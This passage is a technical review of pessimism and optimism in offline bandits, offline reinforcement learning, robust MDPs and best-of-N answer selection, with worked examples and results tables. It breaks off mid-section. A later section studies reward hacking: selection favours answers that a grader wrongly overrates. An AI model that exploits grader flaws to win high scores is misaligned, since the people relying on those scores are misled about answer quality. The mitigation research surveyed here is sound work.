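The optimist's condition looks harder to meet, since it requires good data on all the bad arms. Xiao and colleagues turn this into an argument for pessimism. Suppose there are k arms, all with different averages. A random set of m arms has unlimited data, and each of the others has one pull. The upper bound on the pessimist's loss is then lower than the bound on the optimist's unless the well-tested arms are exactly the m worst. All sets of m arms are equally likely, so the pessimist has the better bound with probability at least

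1 − m!(k − m)!/k!.

With two arms, one of them well tested, the probability is 1/2. With ten arms, five of them well tested, there are 252 possible sets of five and the probability is about 0.996.

However, this compares bounds, and an agent can do much better than its bound. Suppose 100 machines have win rates spread evenly from 0 to 1. The agent knows the win rate of one machine, chosen at random, and has seen one pull of each of the others. The pessimist has the better bound in 99% of cases. But it always picks the known machine, which pays 0.5 coins on average, while a greedy agent or an optimist picks a machine that won its only pull, which pays about 0.67. The optimist's bound is poor only because it covers the case where the agent picks the worst machine, which is very unlikely here.

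The pessimist does better when it knows more of the machines' win rates. If it knows three, it picks the best of them and averages about 0.75, and if it knows 50, it averages about 0.98. So the argument for pessimism seems sound when a fair number of machines are well tested, but misleading when only one or two are. These figures are averages over a prior on the win rates, and *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits* (2023) argues that a greedy agent can do far better than a pessimist on this type of measure.

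Xiao and colleagues also measured actual losses in simulations. They used 100 arms with average rewards spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each arm's rewards had a standard deviation of 1. They ran each rule 500 times on each of four kinds of dataset. In two kinds, one arm received 30% of the pulls and the other 99 shared the rest equally. Pessimism did best on both, whether that arm was the best or the tenth best. Optimism did best on the other two kinds, in which either the best arm or the ten best arms received almost no pulls.

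They then counted how often each rule performed best. With two arms and unequal data, pessimism and optimism were each best on half of the problems. As the number of arms grew, with a random half or quarter of them well tested, the share of problems on which pessimism did best quickly approached 100%. This supports the argument when a dataset has many well-tested arms, but the simulations did not include problems with many arms and only one well-tested arm.

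### A criterion that favours pessimism

Since neither the worst case nor the problem-by-problem standard could separate the rules, Xiao and colleagues proposed another criterion. They divide the agent's loss on each problem by the problem's difficulty and look at the worst case of that ratio. They define difficulty as the expected error in estimating the best arm's average when you already know which arm is best. This error is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of pulls of the best arm.

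Pessimism is close to optimal by this criterion, because its ratio never exceeds a constant times the square root of the logarithm of the dataset's size. The greedy and optimistic ratios can grow without limit. Suppose the worse of two arms has a mean reward 0.1 below the better one's and has been pulled only once. As the number of pulls of the better arm grows, the difficulty shrinks towards zero, but the expected loss stays at or above 0.05 for the optimist and about 0.046 for the greedy agent.

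The criterion does seem to have been chosen to fit. The limit on a pessimist's loss and the difficulty are both proportional to 1/√n, so dividing the loss limit by the difficulty must give a nearly constant figure. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the result "only provides a characterization of pessimism".

One could equally well define difficulty by the least-tested of the worse arms, and optimism would then be the optimal rule. The optimist's ratio would stay within a similar limit, for the same reason as before, while the pessimist's could grow indefinitely, as one can see by swapping the numbers of pulls in the two-armed example.

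One argument for the original criterion is that an agent should be able to avoid a large loss when the dataset contains plenty of evidence about the best arm. But it should also be able to avoid one when the dataset clearly shows that every bad arm is bad. The choice between the two criteria depends on which type of dataset is more common. People tend to try good options more often, which favours pessimism, but a particular dataset may not reflect this habit.

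Sentenac and colleagues compare the agent with the policy that produced the data. This criterion has a clearer practical purpose, since a hospital that adopts a new policy will want at least to do no worse than before. In the hundred-machine dataset, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on the agent's shortfall from the old policy is 0.12 for the pessimist and 1 for the optimist. Even when the well-tested machine pays only 30% of the time, the pessimist earns 0.30 coins per pull, compared with 0.32 for the old policy. This is a good reason for pessimism if the main aim is to avoid making things worse, but the pessimist in this example still misses 99 better machines.

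### What "assume the worst" leaves open

Even someone who has settled on pessimism must decide what to be pessimistic about. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, distinguish two rules for an agent whose data leave several possible worlds:

- Policy-centred pessimism finds the lowest value that each policy has in any plausible world, and picks the policy for which this is highest.
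- Value-centred pessimism finds the plausible world in which the best achievable value is lowest, and follows the best policy for that world.

In their example, the agent has two actions, x and y, and two worlds are plausible.

| | World 1 | World 2 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for x | 1 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Reward for y | 0 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Best achievable | 1 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

A policy-centred pessimist compares the worst-case rewards of the two actions, 0.49 for x and 0 for y, and chooses x. A value-centred pessimist assumes the agent is in world 2, because the best achievable reward is lower there, and chooses y. If the agent is in world 1, the value-centred pessimist loses 1 and the policy-centred pessimist loses nothing. In world 2, the policy-centred pessimist loses only 0.02. The value-centred rule does badly because it plans for world 2 even though the choice of action hardly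 matters there.

The two rules agree in an ordinary bandit where each arm has its own confidence interval. Every arm is then at its lower bound in one plausible world, and both rules choose the best arm in that world. They can differ when the plausible worlds link the actions' values, as here, where x is worth less in the world where y is worth more.

Value-centred pessimism persists because many learners store a set of candidate functions for Q\*, the value of each action if the agent acts optimally afterwards. From such a function, a learner can read off the best policy and its value, but it generally can't work out the values of other policies, which the policy-centred rule needs.

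This also rules out useful compromises. Suppose action x gives a reward of 1 in one world and 0 in the other, y does the reverse, and z gives 0.99 in both. A value-centred pessimist never chooses z, because z is not the best action in either world. It therefore risks getting 0 instead of 0.99 for a possible extra 0.01. Liu and colleagues propose a rule that also uses a set of candidate Q\* functions but does choose z. The rule looks for the policy, possibly a random mixture, with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best policy in each world. It gives less weight to a world if, along that world's best policy, the candidate functions fit its rewards and transitions poorly.

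They also prove that sometimes no rule can work without a great deal of data. Suppose an agent chooses between two roads with average rewards of 0.50 and 0.51. The 0.51 road leads to a town where a well-documented action gives a reward of 1. The 0.50 road leads to a town where the same action gives 0, and where one of two untried actions gives 1 and the other −2. The best achievable reward is 1 in both towns, so the optimal values of the two roads differ by only 0.01. But an agent that rightly avoids untried actions loses about 1 if it takes the 0.50 road.

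If the roads pass through enough intermediate places and the data record only single steps, the agent can rarely trace a road to its end. It has to tell the roads apart by a 0.01 difference in reward, which takes on the order of 10,000 records. With fewer, it can do little better than guess, even though the data cover the best policy well and there are only four candidate Q\* functions.

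## What does planning against an adversarial model gain and cost?

The last section's policy-centred pessimist judged each action by its reward in the worst of two plausible worlds. Robust planning applies the same rule to complete models of an environment. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, sets out the general problem. A robust Markov decision process has states, actions, rewards and a discount factor like an ordinary one, but it replaces the single table of transition probabilities with a set of plausible tables, the uncertainty set. The planner looks for the policy π that achieves

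max over π of min over P of value(π, P),

where P is any model in the set. One can picture this as a game. The planner commits to a policy, and an imaginary adversary then picks the model in which that policy does worst.

### A risky action and a safe one

Suppose a risky action yields a reward of 10 with an estimated probability of 0.9 and -20 otherwise, for an average of 7. A safe action always yields 5. An agent that trusts the estimate takes the risky action. But if the data fit any success probability from 0.75 to 0.95, a robust planner takes the safe action, because the risky one averages only 2.5 at 0.75.

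| True success probability | Risky action | Safe action | Gain from playing safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 5 | −3.5 |
| 0.90 | 7 | 5 | −2 |
| 0.833 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 |

The robust choice has an expected return 2 lower than the other action's if the estimate was right, and 2.5 higher if the worst case was true. The two actions have equal expected returns at a success probability of 0.833.

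Only the bottom of the range affects the robust planner's decision, regardless of how likely the low values are. If the bottom were 0.84 instead of 0.75, the risky action's worst case would be 5.2 and the planner would take it. An agent that considered every probability from 0.75 to 0.95 equally likely would expect 5.5 from the risky action and take it, despite a 42% chance that the safe one was better. Under that assumption, the robust planner gives up 0.5 on average to raise its guaranteed minimum from 2.5 to 5.

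*Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief* (2022) makes a related criticism, that robust planning relies on a single pessimistic model even when several policies tie in that model and differ widely in others. For example, if the safe action's reward were 2.5, a robust planner would rate the two actions equally, although the risky one is better at every success probability above 0.75.

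### The robust Bellman equation

With many steps, the planner needs a version of the Bellman equation that includes the adversary. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, give it for the chance of reaching a target. For discounted rewards, it reads

V(s) = max over actions a of min over p in P(s, a) of [r(s, a) + γ × Σ p(s′) V(s′)].

Here P(s, a) is the set of plausible distributions over the next state s′ after action a in state s. This equation differs from the ordinary one only in the minimum, and the planner can still solve it by repeated passes.

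Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, trace the approach to Satia and Lave in 1973. The modern theory dates from 2005, when Iyengar and, separately, Nilim and El Ghaoui showed that solving this equation is an efficient way to find the optimal robust policy under an assumption called rectangularity, explained in the next part.

The minimum often works out to a simple penalty. Kumar, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes*, use this for sets that contain every model within some distance of the estimate. If the distance is the sum of the changes in the probabilities, the planner can take the ordinary value and subtract

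γ × distance × half the gap between the best and worst next-state values.

In the example, lowering the success probability from 0.9 to 0.75 changes two probabilities by 0.15 each, a distance of 0.3. Half the gap between 10 and −20 is 15, so with no discounting the penalty is 0.3 × 15 = 4.5, which lowers the risky action's value from 7 to 2.5. The robust planner therefore behaves much like pessimistic value iteration, except that its penalty also depends on how far apart the outcomes' values are. If failure were worth 0 instead of −20, the penalty would be only 1.5.

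The shortcut allows negative probabilities, and Kumar and colleagues admit that the set may then include "absurd models". For example, if the risky action succeeded only 10% of the time, it would average −17, and the same penalty would lower that to −21.5, which is worse than certain failure.

*Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs* (Wang, Gadot and colleagues, 2024) derives the worst model when the set contains every model within a given Kullback-Leibler divergence of the estimate. The adversary multiplies each next state's probability by a factor that shrinks exponentially as the state's value rises. Lowering the success probability from 0.9 to 0.75 multiplies the chance of failure by 2.5 and the chance of success by 0.83, and requires a divergence of about 0.09.

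A simulator can imitate this adversary by drawing several possible next states and picking one at random, with low-value states more likely to be picked. Any ordinary learning algorithm can train in this simulator. Wang and colleagues tried this on a grid with a cliff, where the agent sometimes slips sideways. The best policy for the estimated model follows the edge, but the learned robust policy keeps away from it. On a simulated running robot, the robust policy got less reward than the ordinary one without disturbances and more when the researchers disturbed the robot's actions.

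### Why the adversary chooses separately in each state

Rectangularity means that the adversary can choose the transition probabilities for each state and action independently. The robust Bellman equation needs this assumption because it takes the worst case in each state separately. Without it, even finding the worst case for a fixed policy is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large problem in a reasonable time. The best policy may also have to depend on what happened earlier.

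The drawback is that a rectangular set can contain worlds worse than any real one. Suppose a boat must cross a lake and return, and each crossing offers the risky and safe actions from before. A steady wind helps in one direction and hinders in the other, so the two success probabilities always add up to 1.7. If one is 0.75, the other is 0.95.

Taking the risky action both ways then gives an average total of 11, whether the wind is strong (2.5 + 8.5) or absent (5.5 + 5.5). Playing safe both ways gives only 10.

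A rectangular adversary can make the wind blow against the boat in both directions. It sets both success probabilities to 0.75, so the risky actions seem to average only 5 in total. The planner therefore chooses the safe action in both directions and gets 10, which is 1 less than it could have averaged in every wind that is actually possible.

A looser assumption, s-rectangularity, lets the uncertainty set link actions within a state but not across states. Suppose a prize lies behind one of two doors. If the adversary can treat the doors separately, it leaves both empty, and the planner expects to win nothing. If it has to put the prize behind one of them, the planner can toss a coin and win half the time. So the best robust policy sometimes has to choose actions at random. Grand-Clément points out that this may be hard to explain in applications such as healthcare.

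Researchers have looked for sets that link different states and still allow a fast solution. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, prove that only the two rectangular kinds work with a Bellman equation in general. The equation solves a separate minimisation in each state, so its answer is right only if a single model in the set gives the minimum in every state. The boat example does not meet this condition, because no single wind is worst for both crossings.

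Some linked sets do work if rewards don't depend on the next state. But Grand-Clément and colleagues show that each gives every policy the same worst case as some rectangular set, so the links don't change the result.

### Ordinary and robust policies in a medical example

Goyal and Grand-Clement measured how much robustness reduces reward in a model of drug dosing. A patient is either in one of five states of health or dead, and a doctor chooses a low, medium or high dose. Lower doses earn more reward per period because they are less invasive, and there is no reward after death. They scaled the rewards so that the ordinary policy, which is optimized for the estimated probabilities, scores 100 if those estimates are right.

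They compared it with two robust policies, one using an s-rectangular set and the other a factor set. In a factor set, every transition distribution is a fixed blend of a few underlying distributions, and the adversary can alter only the underlying distributions. In the table, "error" is the most the adversary can change a probability. The last column averages over 10,000 random models with errors up to that size.

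| Robust policy | Error | Score if estimates are right | Worst case | Ordinary policy's worst case in the same set | Average over random models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor | 0.05 | 100 | 50.3 | 50.3 | 82.1 |
| Factor | 0.09 | 92.9 | 36.6 | 35.6 | 73.8 |
| s-rectangular | 0.05 | 91.5 | 52.1 | 45.8 | 74.5 |
| s-rectangular | 0.09 | 89.6 | 38.7 | 31.5 | 64.9 |

Errors of at most 0.05 in the probabilities can halve the ordinary policy's score. Robust planning recovers only a little of this loss. With an error of 0.09, the s-rectangular policy scores 10.4 points lower than the ordinary policy if the estimates are right and 7.2 points higher in the worst case.

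The researchers did not report the ordinary policy's average over random models. But with an error of 0.05, the factor policy matches the ordinary policy on both other measures, so the two are probably the same. If so, the s-rectangular policy averaged about 8 points less than the ordinary policy when the errors were random and scored about 6 points more when they were adversarial.

Robustness was hardly worthwhile in a second test, on when to repair a deteriorating machine. The factor policy was always identical to the ordinary one, which allows a direct comparison between the ordinary and s-rectangular policies. With an error of 0.09, the s-rectangular policy raised the worst case from 85.5 to 86.6 but lowered the average over random models from 97.6 to 95.8.

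The factor policies did better on average in both tests. Grand-Clément and colleagues later showed that a suitable rectangular set would give the same worst cases, so this advantage can't come from the links between states. It seems to come from the factor set's less extreme shape.

### Offline pessimism as robust planning

An agent with a fixed dataset can use all the models that agree with the data as its uncertainty set. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) shows that several families of pessimistic methods then amount to robust planning with different uncertainty sets.

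Many offline methods let the Bellman equation take its maximum only over actions that appear in the data. This is equivalent to planning with a set in which

- recorded actions have exactly the outcomes and frequencies in the data;
- any other action leads to an imaginary state that the agent can never leave, where the reward could be anything in the possible range.

The adversary always picks the lowest reward, so if rewards run from −1 to 1 and γ is 0.9, an unrecorded action has a value of −10. R-MAX does the opposite, valuing unfamiliar actions as if they led to the highest possible reward forever.

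The first condition shows a weakness of these methods. The set allows no uncertainty about a recorded action, even one recorded only once, so an agent protected against actions missing from the data can still overvalue those it has rarely seen. In the hundred-machine dataset, it would assign a value of 1.0 to a machine that won its only pull and choose it over the well-tested one.

Other methods train the policy against the worst model in a set close to the one that best fits the data. A third family subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the reward. Ni and colleagues connect this to a softer form of robustness, in which the adversary may choose any model but incurs a penalty that grows with the model's distance from the estimate. When the adversary's penalty is high, the result is roughly the ordinary value minus a penalty proportional to the variance of the next state's value.

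That variance includes ordinary chance, so the formula would penalise a gamble with perfectly known odds, much as a risk-averse agent would. In practice, researchers replace the variance with the disagreement among several learned models, which shrinks as data accumulate. Penalties therefore match robust planning less closely for this family than for the first.

Ni and colleagues also show what a robust planner can miss. In their example, an agent has 100 rounds to play, with many records of an arm that pays half the time and none of a second arm. A robust planner with a large enough penalty takes the familiar arm every time. A Bayesian agent, which averages over the plausible models and plans to learn as it goes, tries the second arm first. If that arm pays 10% of the time, each trial costs 0.4 coins on average, and the agent soon stops. If it pays 90% of the time, the agent gains an average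 of 0.4 coins in nearly every round. The comparison favours the Bayesian agent because it can use what it learns during those rounds, an advantage it would not have if it had to commit to one arm in advance.

### Choosing the set

Planning against the worst model in a set gives results that depend heavily on which models the set includes. Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2025), in *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning*, start from the risk of disappointment, the chance that a policy earns less than the planner's estimate. They include every model within ρ of the observed frequencies, as measured by a version of the Kullback-Leibler divergence suited to sequences of states. The risk of disappointment then falls exponentially at rate ρ as the data grow. They prove that, in the long run, no other method whose risk falls as fast gives higher estimates.

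Suppose the risky action succeeded in 90 of 100 independent trials and the planner accepts a 1 in 1,000 risk. Then ρ is ln(1,000)/100, or about 0.07, and the lowest success probability in the set is about 0.75, as in the original example. With 900 successes in 1,000 trials, the lowest probability is 0.86. This raises the risky action's worst case to 5.8, so the robust planner chooses that action.

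Li and colleagues use a non-rectangular uncertainty set, which makes the worst case hard to compute. The running time of their method for finding it grows exponentially with the number of states and actions.

Knowledge of how the environment works can also shrink the set. Schnitzer and colleagues give the example of a Mars rover that receives commands over two unreliable satellite channels. At each position, the chance that a command gets through is a known weighted average of the two channels' unknown reliabilities. Suppose the data put one reliability between 0.8 and 0.9 and the other between 0.6 and 0.7. At a position that depends equally on both, the chance must lie between 0.7 and 0.8, even if the rover has never been there. A method that treated each position separately would have to allow any value from 0 to 1 there.

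Solving the problem with the exact set is again too hard, so the method uses slightly larger sets that enclose it and are easier to handle. The guarantee still holds because the larger sets contain the true model whenever the exact set does. In tests, the resulting estimates were much tighter than those from separate intervals.

Another approach starts from a few candidate models, such as one for each pattern of customer demand, and allows any mixture of them. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (2026) points out that the resulting set is small when the candidates agree and large when they differ, so nobody has to choose a radius. But if all the candidates share the same mistake, the set would be small and exclude the true model.

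More data can't determine how large the set should be if the world may change after training. *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports tests of radii from 1 to 50 on a simulated hopping robot. A small radius was enough when the researchers added little noise at test time. With four times as much noise, a radius of 1 did poorly, while 20 or 50 restored the performance. The designer therefore has to guess how much the world will change, and the old data may not be enough to tell.

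### Optimism about oneself and pessimism about an opponent

An agent that can still gather data may want a robust policy too. For example, a brake designer can test brakes on many surfaces but wants them to work on the worst surface the car will meet. For such problems, Curi, Bogunovic and Krause (2021) propose RH-UCRL in *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The algorithm treats the surface as an opponent's choice and uses both optimism and pessimism.

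Suppose the data so far leave these ranges for how well each way of braking works:

| | Dry road | Icy road |
|---|---|---|
| Hard braking | 8 to 10 | 1 to 7 |
| Gentle braking | 5 to 6 | 4 to 6 |

RH-UCRL first picks the agent's policy using the top of each range, while still assuming the opponent picks the worst surface. Hard braking scores 7 and gentle braking scores 6, so it picks hard braking. It then uses the bottom of each range to pick the opponent's surface, which is ice. The next test is therefore hard braking on ice, the combination with the most uncertain outcome.

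If hard braking scores between 2 and 3 on ice, the agent switches to gentle braking. If it scores between 6 and 7, the agent has found a policy with a guaranteed score of 6. A pure pessimist would have chosen gentle braking, which guarantees 4, and never learned how hard braking scores on ice. An optimist that ignored the opponent could have kept testing hard braking on dry roads.

The argument for this rule resembles the one for UCB1. As long as the ranges are right, the best achievable worst-case score is at most the top of the range for the combination the agent is about to test, and the chosen policy's worst-case score is at least the bottom. The policy therefore falls short of the best by at most the width of the range, here 6, and the test narrows that range. After the last test, the algorithm returns the policy with the highest pessimistic score, because no more data will arrive to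 correct an overestimate.

When the model is a neural network instead of a table, the algorithm searches for the most and least favourable dynamics within the model's uncertainty. Curi and colleagues prove that the average shortfall goes to zero for a standard class of smooth models, provided the true dynamics stay within the model's error bands. They call such a model calibrated, which is different from calibrated belief.

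RH-UCRL was tested on swinging up a pendulum while an opponent interfered. A method with no deliberate exploration never learned the movement. An optimistic method that ignored the opponent learned it, but its performance fell sharply as the interference grew, while RH-UCRL's fell less. RH-UCRL requires that the designer can play the opponent's part during training, for instance by changing the road surface, and can start again after each failure.

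## Does marking down unfamiliar answers stop a language model from gaming its grader?

Developers can often get better answers from a language model without further training by using best-of-N sampling. The model writes N answers to a question, a reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The reward model, or grader, is another neural network, usually trained on people's comparisons of pairs of answers. Picking the highest score favours answers that the grader overrates, and, as in offline learning, the grader gets no new feedback during scoring to correct its errors.

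### How more choice can make the answer worse

Suppose a grader scores a model's answers to a question. Half the answers are right and score 0.9, 49% are wrong and score 0, and 1% are wrong but score 1, perhaps because they are long and confident. Best-of-N picks a right answer only if the N answers include a right one and no overrated one. The probability of this is 0.99^N − 0.49^N, which is 50% for N = 1, 93% for N = 6, 53% for N = 64 and 0.6% for N = 512.

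The winning score keeps rising while the accuracy falls. Researchers call this reward hacking, although the model has not changed. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that best-of-N can return only answers the model would have written anyway, so finding a rare flaw in the grader depends on how often the model's answers exploit it and how many answers the model writes.

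A grader can therefore be right about 99% of answers and still be nearly useless when N is large. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Whether or Where?* that at N = 64 about half of the selected answers come from the top 1% of scores. Ordinary measures of a grader's accuracy average over all the answers, so they can miss a fault in that top 1%.

The decline may also come too late to matter. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, consider normally distributed scores that are higher on average for right answers but more spread out for wrong ones. The best wrong score catches up with the best right one at roughly

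N = exp(difference in averages² / (2 × difference in standard deviations²)).

If the averages differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 for right answers and 1.4 for wrong ones, this is about 23 answers. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.2, it is about 270,000, which few developers would ever reach. On public sets of answers from five tasks, Gui and colleagues found that failures among the top scores were rare and occurred only in code generation. Those sets had only 32 answers per question, so a decline with more answers is still possible.

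### Limiting how far selection can go

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out how much reward best-of-N can lose. Let ε² be the grader's average squared error on the model's own answers. Let C measure how much a good policy has to change the model's behaviour. In the example C is 2, because a policy that gave only right answers would make each of them twice as likely. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the loss is at most

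C/N + √(N × ε²).

The first term shrinks as N grows, because the model is more likely to have written a good answer. The second grows because best-of-N can make an answer up to N times as likely. If the grader's errors are concentrated on the answers whose probability rises most, the average squared error on selected answers can be N times ε².

With C near 1 and ε = 0.01, this limit is lowest, at about 0.09, when N is about 34. Huang and colleagues prove that an ideal method would lose only about 0.01, and that in general no choice of N reduces best-of-N's loss to that level.

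Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, limits how much selection can favour any answer. It returns each answer with probability

model's probability × max(0, (score − c)/β).

The developer chooses β, and the algorithm sets the cutoff c so that the probabilities add up to 1. In the example, β = 0.1 gives a cutoff of 0.71. Right answers become 1.9 times as likely as before and overrated ones 2.9 times as likely, so the method returns a right answer 97% of the time. Once N is large enough to carry out this sampling, increasing it further does no harm. But the developer still has to choose β well, because with β = 0.001 the method would return an overrated answer every time.

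Huang and colleagues tested this on Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, with 8,192 answers per question. On the grade-school maths problems in GSM8K, best-of-N with a small grader called OASST lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single answer, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest grader, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%. The researchers used the best β but did not tune N, which favours their method, but many of the differences were still within the margin of error. They suggest that this is because each answer was simply right or wrong. Their theory predicts that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is nearly optimal in that case.

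Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, propose a simpler fix, picking at random from the highest-scoring answers. In the example, picking from the top half would give a right answer 98% of the time for large N. They judge methods by win rate, which is how often the selected answer beats an ordinary one from the same model. By this measure, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is close to optimal, and the method of Huang and colleagues can do much worse. Win rate doesn't measure how bad a bad answer is, so it is better suited to judging a chatbot's style than medical advice.

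### A penalty for unfamiliar answers

All these rules look only at an answer's score. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, also try to detect which answers the grader is likely to misjudge. Their method has three steps:

- They take the features that the grader computes from a question and answer in its first ten layers, before it arrives at a score.
- They train a separate network to predict those features, using answers that the language model wrote to GSM8K training problems.
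- For each new answer, they subtract a multiple of this network's squared prediction error from the grader's score.

The network predicts well for answers like those it trained on and badly for unfamiliar ones. Training it requires no answer key or human judgments.

The idea comes from random network distillation, an exploration method that gives an agent a bonus for reaching situations where a network predicts badly. The bonus leads the agent to seek out what is new, and it fades for any one situation because the network keeps training as the agent explores. Yu and colleagues turn the bonus into a penalty and call the result caution. They also leave the network fixed after training, since selecting an answer gives no new information about whether the grader was right.

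They tested caution with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the language model and OASST as the grader. Besides GSM8K, they used MATH-500, which has harder maths problems, and BigBench-Hard, a mixture of difficult reasoning tasks. The table gives the highest percentage of correct answers at any N up to 512, then the percentage at N = 512.

| Task | Grader only | Grader and penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
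| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty raised accuracy at N = 512 by 9.6 percentage points and peak accuracy by 3.3 points. The paper's headline gain of 15.5% is the relative increase from the final accuracy without the penalty to the peak accuracy with it. Accuracy still fell after its peak with the penalty, but by much less.

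On BigBench-Hard, the best approach was to ignore the grader's score. Selecting answers by that score lowered accuracy to 1.7%, so the top scores must have gone overwhelmingly to wrong answers. If the score had been unrelated to correctness, selecting by it would have amounted to picking at random, and accuracy would not have changed with N. Subtracting a penalty helps when a score is roughly right but noisy, but when the score is highest for wrong answers, using it does harm unless the penalty is strong enough to outweigh it.

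### What the penalty detects

The penalty worked surprisingly well on BigBench-Hard, given that the prediction network was trained only on answers to grade-school maths problems. One explanation is that the network detects something more general than unfamiliar reasoning. The GSM8K prompt requires the final number on a line in a set format. In one example, the answer that the grader ranked first out of 1,000 was long, wrong and missing that line, and the penalty moved it down to 996th place. On another question, the penalty moved a short, correct answer in the required format from 976th place to first.

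Yu and colleagues say that on easier problems most answers contain the right number but some do not format it as instructed, and that the penalty filters these out. So part of the gain probably comes from better formatting, and a simple program that discarded badly formatted answers might achieve much of that gain.

Two other tests show that prediction error is only a rough measure of uncertainty. Yu and colleagues replaced the grader's features with those of a random network, as in the original exploration method. At the penalty strength that worked best for caution, this reduced accuracy at N = 512 from 81.0% to 74.9%, compared with 71.2% with no penalty. They also tried larger prediction networks, which predicted the grader's features more accurately but led to slightly worse selections. This is probably because the larger networks predicted well even for unfamiliar answers, so prediction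 error distinguished those answers less clearly from familiar ones. The size of the penalty therefore depends on the design of the network as well as on how unfamiliar the answer is.

Yu and colleagues also prove that caution beats best-of-N in a simplified model. In this model, true quality depends on a few features, which the grader judges correctly. All the grader's errors come from other features that don't affect quality, so penalising those features removes errors without losing anything. But the proof assumes that an answer is never good because it is unusual, and the main question is whether that is true of real answers.

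### Hedging with a few true scores

A developer who can check some answers can also hedge, which means relying less on the score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proposes this remedy and compares best-of-N to an auction in which the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. One version of hedging picks among the N answers at random, with probability proportional to exp(k × score). The score has no effect when k is 0, and the rule approaches best-of-N as k grows. In the earlier example, k = 6 gives a right answer 96% of the time for large N.

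Their algorithm, HedgeTune, chooses k or N using a sample of answers that have both the grader's scores and true scores, which might come from a better but more expensive grader. In a simulation where the grader was wrong only about the 5% of answers it scored highest, hedging raised true reward by about 10% over best-of-N once N reached about 50. They also trained small graders on preferences, a quarter of which were deliberately mislabelled in some runs. Hedging again avoided the decline, and when a grader's scores consistently conflicted with true quality, the best setting ignored the grader, as on BigBench-Hard.

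True quality can change direction more than once as N grows, although Khalaf and colleagues state that it has at most one peak or trough, which would make the best N easy to find. Suppose the right answers are those the grader ranks between the 80th and 95th percentiles and those above the 99.9th. Accuracy is then about 15% for N = 1, 50% for N = 10, 10% for N = 100 and nearly 100% for N = 10,000. Gui and colleagues prove a more careful claim, that accuracy changes direction at most as many times as average quality does when one moves up the grader's ranking.

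Hedging and caution need different information. Hedging needs true scores but no extra network. It cannot distinguish a good answer from a bad one with the same score, but caution can if the bad one looks unfamiliar. Yu and colleagues compared their penalty on GSM8K with several alternatives, including random selection weighted by score and the method of Huang and colleagues. They report that the penalty limited the decline most and combining it with the other methods was about as stable as using it alone.

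### When unusual answers are good

Suppose the 1% of answers with a score of 1 in the first example were brilliant instead of wrong. Best-of-N with N = 512 would then pick one of them more than 99% of the time, but a penalty for unfamiliar answers might reject them all. The scores are the same in both cases, so no rule based on scores alone can distinguish the two cases.

The method in *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) selects more aggressively when only a few answers score near the maximum, in case these are rare good answers, and more cautiously when many do. With language models of 2 to 7 billion parameters and up to 1,024 answers, the method of Huang and colleagues stopped improving early, while Best-of-Tails reached higher accuracy and largely avoided the decline of best-of-N. The pattern of high scores can still be misleading, as the example shows. Gui and colleagues instead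 check a sample of top-scoring answers against the truth and limit N if those answers are worse than average.

Extreme pessimism can make a good answer indistinguishable from bad ones. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) gives an example in which every answer is bad according to at least one plausible reward function. A pessimist that scores each answer by its lowest reward under any of these functions gives them all 0 and cannot pick out the good one.

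Marking down unfamiliar answers also offers little protection against grader errors that affect ordinary answers. If the model often writes long answers and the grader overrates length, the prediction network will have been trained on many long answers and will not penalise them.

The evidence for caution comes from a 3-billion-parameter model, mostly with one small grader, on questions with an answer key. Best-of-N did well with the larger graders in Huang and colleagues' tests on GSM8K, so caution may have less to correct there. Developers can also use an answer key to tune the penalty. At N = 512 on GSM8K, accuracy was 72.5% with a weak penalty and 81.0% with a stronger one. For essays or advice, developers would have no key to tune it with, and the answers might have no standard format for the penalty to detect.

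## How much bias is best, and what decides it?

A learning agent usually has no correct values to tune its bias against, and whether overestimating or underestimating is more useful can depend on the task. *Maxmin Q-learning* (Lan, Pan and colleagues, 2020) showed this dependence in a problem with only two states.

The agent starts in state A. Going right ends the episode with a reward of 0. Going left leads to state B, which offers eight actions, each with a random reward within 1 of the same average. This average is 0.1 in one version of the problem, so the agent should go left, and −0.1 in the other, so it should go right.

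Lan and colleagues compared three algorithms on both versions:

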